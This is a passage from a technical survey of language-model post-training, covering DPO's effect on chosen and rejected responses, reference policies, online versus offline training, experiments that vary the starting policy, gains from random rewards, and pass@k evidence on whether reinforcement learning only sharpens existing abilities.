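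Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced the pattern in a classifier with three options. They first trained it towards option 0, to imitate SFT, and then only against option 1. Options 1 and 2 both became less likely, and option 0 gained the probability they lost. Their remedy changes the optimiser but not the data, computing each update at slightly altered output-layer weights. In tests of the general technique on GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, the chosen responses became more likely and the model's favourite responses stopped gaining probability. At least part of the problem therefore comes from how training reaches the DPO optimum rather than from the preferences themselves.

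### The choice of reference policy

The reference policy enters the DPO loss as one number per pair, which measures how much more likely it makes the chosen response than the rejected one. In the earlier example this difference was 2. Suppose a developer replaced the reference with a model that favoured the rejected response by 15. The unchanged policy would then be 17 ahead of its reference, and the loss would start at 0.17 instead of 0.69. The pair would have little effect on training, although the policy barely prefers the better response. A reference that favoured the chosen response by 15 would instead produce strong updates from the start.

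Developers usually avoid such distortions by using the starting policy as the reference. If another model wrote the pairs, they can first run SFT on the chosen responses to bring the starting policy closer to the data. Rafailov and colleagues recommended this when no suitable SFT model is available. Hong and colleagues found that SFT on the chosen responses makes the rejected ones more likely too. DPO is then less likely to train the model against text it would never have written.

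This preparation doesn't guarantee that the chosen responses will become more likely during DPO. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, cite a result that almost guarantees the reverse. If SFT worked perfectly, the reference would write responses with exactly the frequencies of the chosen ones in the data. The average change in their log-probability would then be

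$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is never positive. Any change to the policy would lower the average, including a change that improved it. Real SFT only approximates this condition, but Ren and Sutherland did find that the chosen responses fell further in DPO when SFT had gone on for longer.

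As an alternative, they proposed running SFT on the rejected responses as well. The later updates against those responses then apply to text that is already plausible under the model, which weakens the squeezing. Before DPO, the model trained this way was slightly worse than one trained only on chosen responses, winning 47 per cent of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude. Two passes later, its win rate with Claude as judge had fallen to 54 per cent.

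### Adding an imitation term

Another remedy is to keep imitating the chosen response during preference training, as ORPO and CPO do. Developers can add the same imitation term to the DPO loss, which then depends on the probability of the chosen response as well as on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. This addition prevented the collapse in the refusal experiment. However, Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by using plain DPO on only the 5 per cent of pairs whose two responses the model represented most differently.

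An imitation term protects the chosen responses in the dataset, which may not include everything the developer wants to keep. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token, plus an imitation term. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and over 96 per cent of the widening gap between chosen and rejected responses came from pushing the rejected ones down. By the end of training, the model gave each token of a rejected response, on average, about a millionth of its original probability.

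Yuan then tested three tasks. Accuracy barely changed at extracting details from a filing, and fell by 3.5 percentage points at writing tool calls, which the preference data covered. It fell by 30 points on a task where the model had to reply with one of five fixed labels. None of the preference pairs included such labels, and most of them rewarded answers of around 200 words. This looks like a result of learning from a narrow set of comparisons, but Yuan ran no control without the imitation term, so it's unclear whether the term reduced the damage or contributed to it.

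### Online and offline training

Online training addresses the mismatch more directly by sampling new responses from the current policy throughout the run, whereas offline training uses a fixed dataset. If a bad response becomes more likely, online training will soon sample it, and the judge can reject it. The rejected responses are also ones the model actually writes, which weakens the squeezing effect.

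In early 2024, researchers disagreed about whether training on fresh samples from the policy was worth the extra effort. Tajwar and colleagues found that it depended on how often the reference policy already wrote good responses. They used simple rewards based on length, so they knew exactly which responses were best. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference policy seldom wrote, fresher samples worked better. When it favoured responses of average length, fresh and stale samples did about equally well. Fresh samples helped most when the original preference data also differed greatly from what the reference policy wrote.

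The same experiments also show that pushing down rejected responses has benefits. When good responses were rare, offline DPO did much better than imitating the chosen responses, because imitation alone moved the policy too slowly. Combining DPO with fresh samples worked best. The chosen responses became less likely when Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs from AlpacaFarm, but more likely when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They attribute this difference to UltraFeedback's pairs, which often come from models of very different ability. That explanation agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding about dissimilar pairs.

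Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a tighter comparison, using the same loss for online and offline training and an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. The online runs had no extra human information, because the preference model was trained on the same pairs that the offline runs used directly. Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets they tested, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

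They then tried to explain the gap by ruling out possible causes. To test whether it arose because online training covered a wider range of responses, they shuffled all the responses generated during online training and used them for offline training. This gave the offline run identical coverage but brought little improvement on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, it nearly closed the gap. To test whether the offline responses were too poor, they replaced them with excellent ones from the finished online policy. The offline model still ended up only slightly better than the SFT model.

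Data that resembled the starting policy's own responses did help. Good examples therefore weren't enough for this kind of training; the comparisons had to be between responses the model was likely to produce. The shuffling result also shows the limits of the coverage theorems for DPO, which account for what a dataset contains but not the order in which a changing policy trains on it. A little shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to come from the exact current policy.

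Tang and colleagues also found that the chosen responses in the original dataset became less likely in every run, including the online runs that produced the best policies. A falling log-probability is therefore an unreliable sign, by itself, that training is failing. Most of their experiments used policies with only 770 million parameters. The gap between online and offline training persisted in larger policies, but they did not test the strongest models of the time.

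More recent work supports fresh sampling, but not in every case. Kim and colleagues argue for updating both the reference and the dataset between rounds. But *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes a related problem in GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, where penalising tokens in wrong answers can hold back the probability of right ones. In the refusal experiment, a fixed set of clearly different responses from other models did better than a fixed set of the model's own responses.

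### When the gain comes from a better teacher

If the preference data come from a better model than the SFT data did, that difference may explain some of the improvement after preference learning. Zephyr's SFT examples, for instance, came from GPT-3.5, but its preference data drew on GPT-4.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found that this imbalance accounted for nearly all of the improvement from AI feedback in the pipelines they studied. When GPT-4 wrote the SFT examples, SFT alone did better than the existing pipelines of SFT followed by AI feedback. Tajwar and colleagues see this as consistent with their own results: once SFT has made the judge's preferred responses common, the choice of training method makes little difference.

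The finding weakens many claims about what preference learning adds, because comparing it with a poorly prepared SFT model can make it look indispensable. It doesn't show that imitation can always replace preferences. In Tunstall and colleagues' ablations, DPO on UltraFeedback improved the SFT model, whereas more SFT on the top-rated responses made it worse. But those responses came from a mixture of models, so this didn't test imitation of GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues also found that the benefit of AI feedback varied with the base model, the judge and the evaluation method.

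### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from preference pairs written by weaker models, which suggests that preference learning is not mainly a way to copy a better teacher. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on pairs in which a three-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. No annotator compared the responses; the larger model's answer always counted as better. The student's average score over eleven benchmarks matched that of Tülu 3, which had the same base model but much stronger supervision. Imitating weak responses, by contrast, can make a stronger student worse.

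The hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two responses can teach a model even if both are poor. Suppose the student's reasoning rates 5 on some scale, the chosen response 3 and the rejected response 1. Training the student to imitate the chosen response pulls it from 5 towards 3. A preference update moves it in the direction from 1 to 3, which can raise it above 5. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, where the gap between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student.

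This is the same subtraction that turned a preference for "No" over "Never" into "Yes". What the two responses share cancels, and training extrapolates along the remaining difference. This works well if that difference is mostly one of quality, but if the larger model's answers were mainly longer, the student would mainly learn to write longer answers. Using two models from the same family probably helps, because their answers likely share many incidental habits.

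The Allen Institute used the approach for OLMo 3, pairing responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Preference data from other models can thus work well for a major open release, provided that the preferred response in each pair is much better than the rejected one.

Delta learning challenges the view that preference data must contain responses better than the student's own, but it casts much less doubt on the need for a competent starting policy. Geng and colleagues' student had already learned to answer questions, and its best answers were better than any in the pairs. The pairs indicated how answers could improve, but the student had to be able to produce the better answers itself. A base model that had never learned to reply to requests would have had no such answers to move towards, and neither of its teachers' responses would have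 been a good substitute.

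## Experiments that vary the starting policy

Researchers who compare losses or datasets usually start from a model that already writes fluent text, so their results can't show what preference learning does without such a model. A more direct test keeps the feedback the same and changes the starting policy. The earliest evidence of this kind comes from simulated robots and video games, and it is also the best counterexample to the claim that preference learning needs a competent starting policy.

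### Learning from a random start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons to train policies for simulated robots and Atari games. Each policy started with random weights and had no demonstrations to learn from. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. As in RLHF, a reward model learned from their choices and supplied the reward, but the contractors kept judging new clips throughout training.

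With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues trained agents that did nearly as well on eight robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500, the agents learned a good deal in most of the seven Atari games. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. This is a clear case of expansion, because an untrained robot would almost never complete a backflip by chance.

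The contractors could give useful feedback without seeing a success. For the one-legged robot, their instructions were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, to treat moving left as worse than staying still, and to use height to settle near ties. Two clips in which the robot falls over immediately will still usually differ by these criteria. The reward model learned from such comparisons, and a policy trained on its scores produced slightly better clips for the next round.

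Short clips also made it easier to tell which actions had helped. The reward model scored each time step separately, and the sum of those scores predicted which clip the contractors would choose. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the policy at every step. This resembles the theorem on process rewards, where checking each step avoids exponential growth in the feedback needed.

A language model with random weights offers no such starting point, because annotators could not rank its gibberish and, in ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished reply. An Atari player also chooses from at most 18 actions at each step, far fewer than the number of tokens available to a language model.

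Even with these advantages, the reward model learned just part of the task when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

### Games where random play was not enough

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added games in which random play hardly ever scores. Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In most of these experiments, a program replaced the annotator and chose whichever clip scored more points, or recorded a tie if neither scored. A large share of the comparisons in these two games were ties, so the reward model had little to learn from. Similarly, Razin and colleagues' policy gradient vanished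 when all of a model's responses earned the same reward.

Demonstrations solved much of the problem. Ibarz and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate a few episodes recorded by an expert game tester, then applied preference learning. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, was enough to improve the results significantly. In Q*bert, agents that started from demonstrations did better with about 1,100 comparisons than agents without them did with 6,800. Demonstrations helped even when the agents remained far below the expert's level. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents scored only about 3,000 points after preference learning, while the tester averaged 33,000.

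In the driving game Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance. The tester averaged 641 points, whereas agents trained on preferences alone reached about 1,600. An imitation term stayed in the loss throughout training and held the agents back once they could beat the tester. Phasing that term out improved the results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Thoughtful annotators can sometimes make up for a poor starting policy. Random driving seldom overtakes other cars in Enduro, but Christiano and colleagues' contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. In the harder games, Ibarz and colleagues' annotators similarly favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the agents got stuck repeating the favoured behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge,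 where the annotators also penalised deaths, the agent became passive.

### Changing how likely one behaviour is

Atari games differ in many ways besides how often random play succeeds. Clay and colleagues isolated this factor in their film-quotation experiment by making two copies of each language model. They fine-tuned one copy to write the quotation more often, and trained the other against the quotation until it stopped appearing. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to the original models and both kinds of copy.

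| Model | Unmodified, before | After all-or-nothing reward | After partial credit | Raised copy, before | After all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |

The suppressed copies never wrote the quotation after training with either reward. Among the other models, the starting probability of writing it mattered much more than model size. After fine-tuning had raised its starting probability to 8 per cent, the smallest model ended up writing the quotation far more often than the unmodified Qwen3-8B.

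These results don't establish a fixed threshold. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then improved rapidly, so a shorter run would have looked like a failure. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate had risen about twentyfold by the end of its run, and more training might have raised it further. Even the unmodified Qwen3-8B, with no successes in 10,000 samples, could have had a true success rate as high as 0.03 per cent.

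The partial credit depended on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn a response into the quotation. A response with one wrong letter in the 68-character quotation earned 0.985 out of 1, so correcting the last mistakes added little reward. This may explain why Qwen3-1.7B stopped near 50 per cent.

### A start at 4 per cent

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a problem from AIME 2025, where the task is to count the pairs of integers between -100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. They measured the model's success rate on 128 samples.

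| Version | Before | After all-or-nothing reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper concludes that the unmodified model stalled under the all-or-nothing reward because it lacked coverage. This is hard to accept, because a model with a success rate of 3.92 per cent gives a correct answer about once in every 25 attempts, often enough to appear in any ordinary training run. Qwen2-7B started slightly lower on the quotation, at 3.52 per cent, and reached 99.9 per cent with the same kind of reward.

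The difference may arise because every correct copy of the quotation is the same text, so each success makes the same sequence of tokens more likely, whereas correct solutions to a maths problem vary, and each one reinforces somewhat different reasoning. The run may also have ended too early. The measurements are also rough. With 128 samples, the true rate could have been anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent before training and from 6 to 17 per cent afterwards.

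Partial credit made a much larger difference. The equation factorises as $(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y) = 0$. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51, but both include $(0, 0)$, so the answer is 117. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each response for five steps towards this answer. Credit rose from 0.05 for the first step to 0.25 for the last, and totalled 0.6. The answer 118, which counts $(0, 0)$ twice, also earned 0.6.

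The suppressed copy's average reward climbed to about 0.6, the maximum for a response without the correct final answer. It had apparently relearned most of the reasoning but never gave the correct answer, 117, which Clay and colleagues had trained it to avoid. Partial credit can bring a policy close to success, but the policy still has to sample the last step.

Clay and colleagues argue that dense rewards can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces. Their maths result is weak evidence for this, because a model with a 3.92 per cent success rate has a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so the training was sharpening an ability the model already had. When a model started with no successes, dense rewards produced none. The reward was also unusually good, because they had designed it around a single problem whose solution they knew. The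 backflips that Christiano and colleagues trained remain better evidence that graded feedback can produce new behaviour.

### Starting from early pretraining checkpoints

A more natural way to vary the starting policy is to stop pretraining at different points. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They rewarded correct final answers and gave a little credit for the right format.

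At 4 billion tokens, about a fifth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for a model this size, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 per cent to 18 per cent. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning when SFT used one solution per problem. Each training step used 32 answers to each of 512 problems, so even with a 2 per cent success rate, about 330 of the 16,384 answers would be correct.

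The early successes depended on the random seed. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed that were otherwise identical to successful ones. Bansal and colleagues report the favourable runs in their main results. In one failed run, the reward on held-out problems stopped rising at 10 per cent, all of it from the credit for format.

Results were worse on MATH, a set of competition problems, where reinforcement learning alone fell short of the standard pipeline throughout pretraining. A larger model, with four billion parameters, started with higher accuracy but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining produced much larger gains and brought reinforcement learning alone level with SFT. Some of that text was worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model had already received part of the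 training that SFT would provide.

Sampling more answers per problem did not make up for a weaker starting policy. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues reached similar final accuracy with 5 samples per problem as with 64, even on problems that the model had solved at most eight times in 64 attempts.

They also dispute the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens. It raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base checkpoint, but when applied after SFT it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They attribute the restricted exploration to SFT. But SFT had already raised pass@32 considerably, which left less room for improvement. From 10 billion tokens onwards, both routes ended with similar pass@32, so the contrast depends largely on which model is the baseline.

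Pass@32 is also a limited test of whether training expands the set of problems a model can solve. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 1 to 10 per cent, its pass@32 rises from 28 to 97 per cent, even though the original model would very probably have solved the problem within a few hundred attempts. Only tests with much larger $k$ can show whether the trained models solved problems that the original models could not. The comparison was also affected by differences in prompting, because base checkpoints could not reliably follow instructions and so saw eight worked examples before each question, while the trained models saw none.

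### Equal accuracy, unequal potential

Bansal and colleagues found that a checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning was a good predictor of its pass@k afterwards. Accuracy on a single attempt can be a poor predictor of how much a checkpoint will improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5 per cent accuracy reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining started even lower, at 2.5 per cent, and gained 79.5 percentage points on average. The starting figures are based on one answer per problem, generated by taking the model's most likely token at each step, so pass@k might have distinguished the checkpoints.

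In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) examined how models reason to explain why some improve more than others from the same training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after identical training Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only 30 per cent.

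Before training, Qwen already checked its work and abandoned failing attempts much more often than Llama did. When Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, reinforcement learning raised its performance to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with correct ones, but placeholder text of the same length did not help. The fine-tuning therefore prepared Llama by making useful kinds of reasoning common, not by teaching it solutions. The experiment used only one game and two small models, but it suggests that a starting policy that produces few correct answers can still be close to producing many more.

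### Which behaviour training selects

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) controlled what their models learned in pretraining. They trained models of 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text mixed with three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. Two sets used different styles of code, and the third used prose. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions and tracked the formats of the answers.

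With a 150-million-parameter model, nearly all answers were in a single format before training had gone through the questions once, and accuracy rose fastest during this shift. The formula for the optimal policy predicts a shift towards formats that earn more reward, but real runs did not always end with the best one. One model began with 62 per cent of its answers in the first code format and 28 per cent in the second, and training switched it almost entirely to the second. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining. The new model started with a similar mix, and its answers in the second format were still more accurate, but training shifted it to the first format and final accuracy was lower.

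Model size also affected the outcome. After pretraining on all three formats, the one-billion-parameter model came to answer in prose, even though prose had been its rarest format and code had been more accurate at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to reach correct answers in ordinary language. If so, which format wins out depends partly on how much each can improve during training, and that can't be determined from its initial frequency or accuracy.

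A KL penalty ten times stronger preserved some of the smaller model's prose answers with little loss in pass@1. It also kept pass@64 steady, whereas pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training with the weaker penalty.

The improvements extended beyond the training questions. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school problems, one of the larger models rose from 33.4 to 43.6 per cent on MATH-500, a harder set. A model that had seen worked solutions only to school problems in pretraining rose from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent. Pretraining on relevant problems thus raised both the starting accuracy and the size of the gain.

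### Gains from random rewards

If training can bring out behaviour that a model already has, some models might improve even when the feedback contains no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the best-known example. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

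Training typically compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, so random rewards should be as likely to lower a response's probability as to raise it. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can change a token's probability, for example to 1.2 times its previous value. This limit can hold back a token with a probability of 1 per cent, but not one at 90 per cent, because a rise of a fifth would take it above 100 per cent. Clipping therefore tends to favour what the model already writes, which for Qwen included reasoning in the form of code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this effect is too small to explain the gains. It proposes that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

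Another explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8 per cent. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen retrieve stored answers. But Mao and colleagues got large gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.

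Clay and colleagues emphasise the choice of prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at maths when they trained it with random rewards on 100 maths prompts. With 10,000 general chat prompts, it barely improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on another. They argue that repeating a narrow set of prompts makes a model more certain of the responses it already favours, which helps if those responses are usually right.

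Clay and colleagues' results with OLMo 3 fit this account less well. The SFT version started at 86 per cent on GSM8K, so its favoured answers to those problems were usually right, yet training with random rewards on 100 maths prompts reduced its accuracy to about 32 per cent. The training prompts may have been harder than GSM8K, but they do not test this. Their comparison changed both the number of prompts and the range of subjects, so it doesn't show which mattered.

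Mao and colleagues think the main factor is how far pretraining has progressed. In OLMo 2, random rewards added 0.5 points early in pretraining and 4.3 points at the end. They added an average of 26.8 points soon after the start of mid-training, a later phase that uses more carefully selected data. That gain came mainly from four of eight runs, and at other mid-training checkpoints the average change was as low as -11.8 points.

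In a better-controlled experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same fixed responses with the same random rewards. When the pretraining checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5. When the mid-training checkpoint had written them, the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9 points and the mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7. Since each pair of runs used identical data, the difference within each pair must come from how the two networks changed in response to it. A starting policy therefore affects training through its weights as well as through the responses it samples.

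## Whether trained models solve problems the base model cannot

If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, a trained model should solve no problem that its starting model couldn't also solve with enough attempts. Researchers test this by comparing the two models' pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, as $k$ grows. Almost all these tests use tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

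Suppose a base model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts at every problem in a set. After training, it solves 60 per cent of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 2 to 60 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves 99 per cent of the problems at least once, while the trained model still solves only 60 per cent. Training has made the model much better at solving problems in one attempt, but it can now solve fewer of them.

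### Lucky guesses and missing successes

In maths, the checker usually looks only at the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number counts as a success. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked one blindly would be right one time in 1,000, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

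With 4,096 tries the chance would be 98 per cent. Real models guess less evenly than this, because they tend to repeat the same few wrong answers. But a model with more varied answers will hit the right one by luck more often, and reinforcement learning usually makes answers less varied. So some of what a trained model seems to lose at large $k$ may be lucky guesses.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. If a model fails all $n$ attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is 17 per cent after 16 failures, 4.6 per cent after 64 and 0.04 per cent after 8,192, and no finite number of attempts brings it to zero.

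### Where base models catch up

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared publicly released models trained on verifiable rewards with the models they were trained from.

| Domain | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
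| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them, typically once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. Two models known for strong AIME results were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models at $k = 1$ but still fell behind as $k$ increased. As training went on, pass@1 rose while pass@256 declined.

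Yue and colleagues checked whether some of the rarest successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems with an accuracy above zero but below 5 per cent, and for 24 of them at least one answer rested on correct reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024, they found correct reasoning for five of six such problems for the base model and four of six for the trained one. Luck therefore explains few of the base models' successes, although even one or two lucky answers matter on a test of 30 problems. They also found that base models overtook trained ones in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by accident.

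The sampling settings may have exaggerated the trained models' losses. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and kept only the top tokens that made up 95 per cent of the probability. When a model is choosing between two tokens, these settings rule out the less likely one if its original probability is below about 14 per cent. Training makes a model more certain at each step, so the settings rule out more alternatives for a trained model than for its base model.

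Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models' output. They rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained models' solutions had low perplexity under the base models. But averaging can hide a decisive step that a base model would almost never produce. One token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4 per cent.

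A smaller replication shows how little some of these comparisons can establish. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports training Qwen3-14B on maths and testing it on 30 problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 problems solved to 19. A model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average will fail all 64 attempts about 37 per cent of the time, so a difference of one problem is well within chance. The more informative result is that the trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model missed. Verma calls the result decisive for that setup and cancelled a longer run because of it, but acknowledges that 30 problems are few and that another recipe, ProRL, might behave differently.

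### Longer training and question-by-question counts

ProRL is Nvidia's method for running reinforcement learning much longer on a broad mix of tasks. It keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference policy, skips prompts whose samples all earn the same reward, and relaxes the clipping rule so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. The ProRL paper argues that base models match trained ones mainly in subjects where they have already had heavy training, such as maths, and that reinforcement learning can add a great deal elsewhere.

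Wu and colleagues recorded which questions ProRL and several other models each solved at least once, so that gains and losses could not cancel out in an average. They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers per maths question for most models, between 1,024 and 16,384 for logic puzzles, and 1,024 or 2,048 for other subjects.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
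| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 reasoning 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (maths only, 256 answers) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Chance alone would not produce this pattern, because a question near the limit of a model's ability is as likely to be lost by bad luck as gained by good luck. But the starting models also had far more questions to lose than to gain. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 questions and missed 841. Training lost 6.8 per cent of the solved questions and gained 5.7 per cent of the missed ones. These rates are similar, so the net loss partly reflects how many questions the starting model could already solve.

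The details partly support ProRL's developers. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside maths. On three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring graphs, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On another graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96 per cent of questions at the first attempt and its starting model 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28 per cent to 4 per cent with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 per cent and its starting model 40 per cent. The answers to that task are single whole numbers, so lucky guesses may have helped the starting model.

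Wu and colleagues found another sign that luck plays some part. In several trained models, token choices became less certain on average, so the wording varied, but final answers became more concentrated. Producing fewer distinct answers gives a model fewer chances of hitting the right one by accident. However, they did not find that the losses were confined to guessable tasks, and ProRL lost 113 questions outside maths.

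Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, using SFT to imitate worked solutions and reinforcement learning to learn only from the model's own attempts. SFT maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning solved more problems than SFT on a single attempt (41 per cent against 36) but fewer within 256 attempts (55 per cent against 67).

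### Rewarding rare successes more

The narrowing might come from the usual training objective rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Ordinary training maximises the average success rate $p$, so raising the rate on one problem from 90 to 100 per cent counts as much as raising it on another from zero to 10. The first is usually much easier because the model already produces many successes to reinforce.

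Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, work out what happens when pass@k itself is the objective. The best policy has the same form as before, but the strength of the KL penalty now depends on the problem:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1 - p^*)^{k-1}}$$

Here $p^*$ is the success rate that the best policy reaches on that problem. A high $p^*$ makes the penalty very strong, so there is little reason to keep improving on easy problems. With $\beta$ at 0.1, solving their equation gives these optimal success rates:

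| Starting success rate | Training for pass@1 | Training for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 51% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90.3% |

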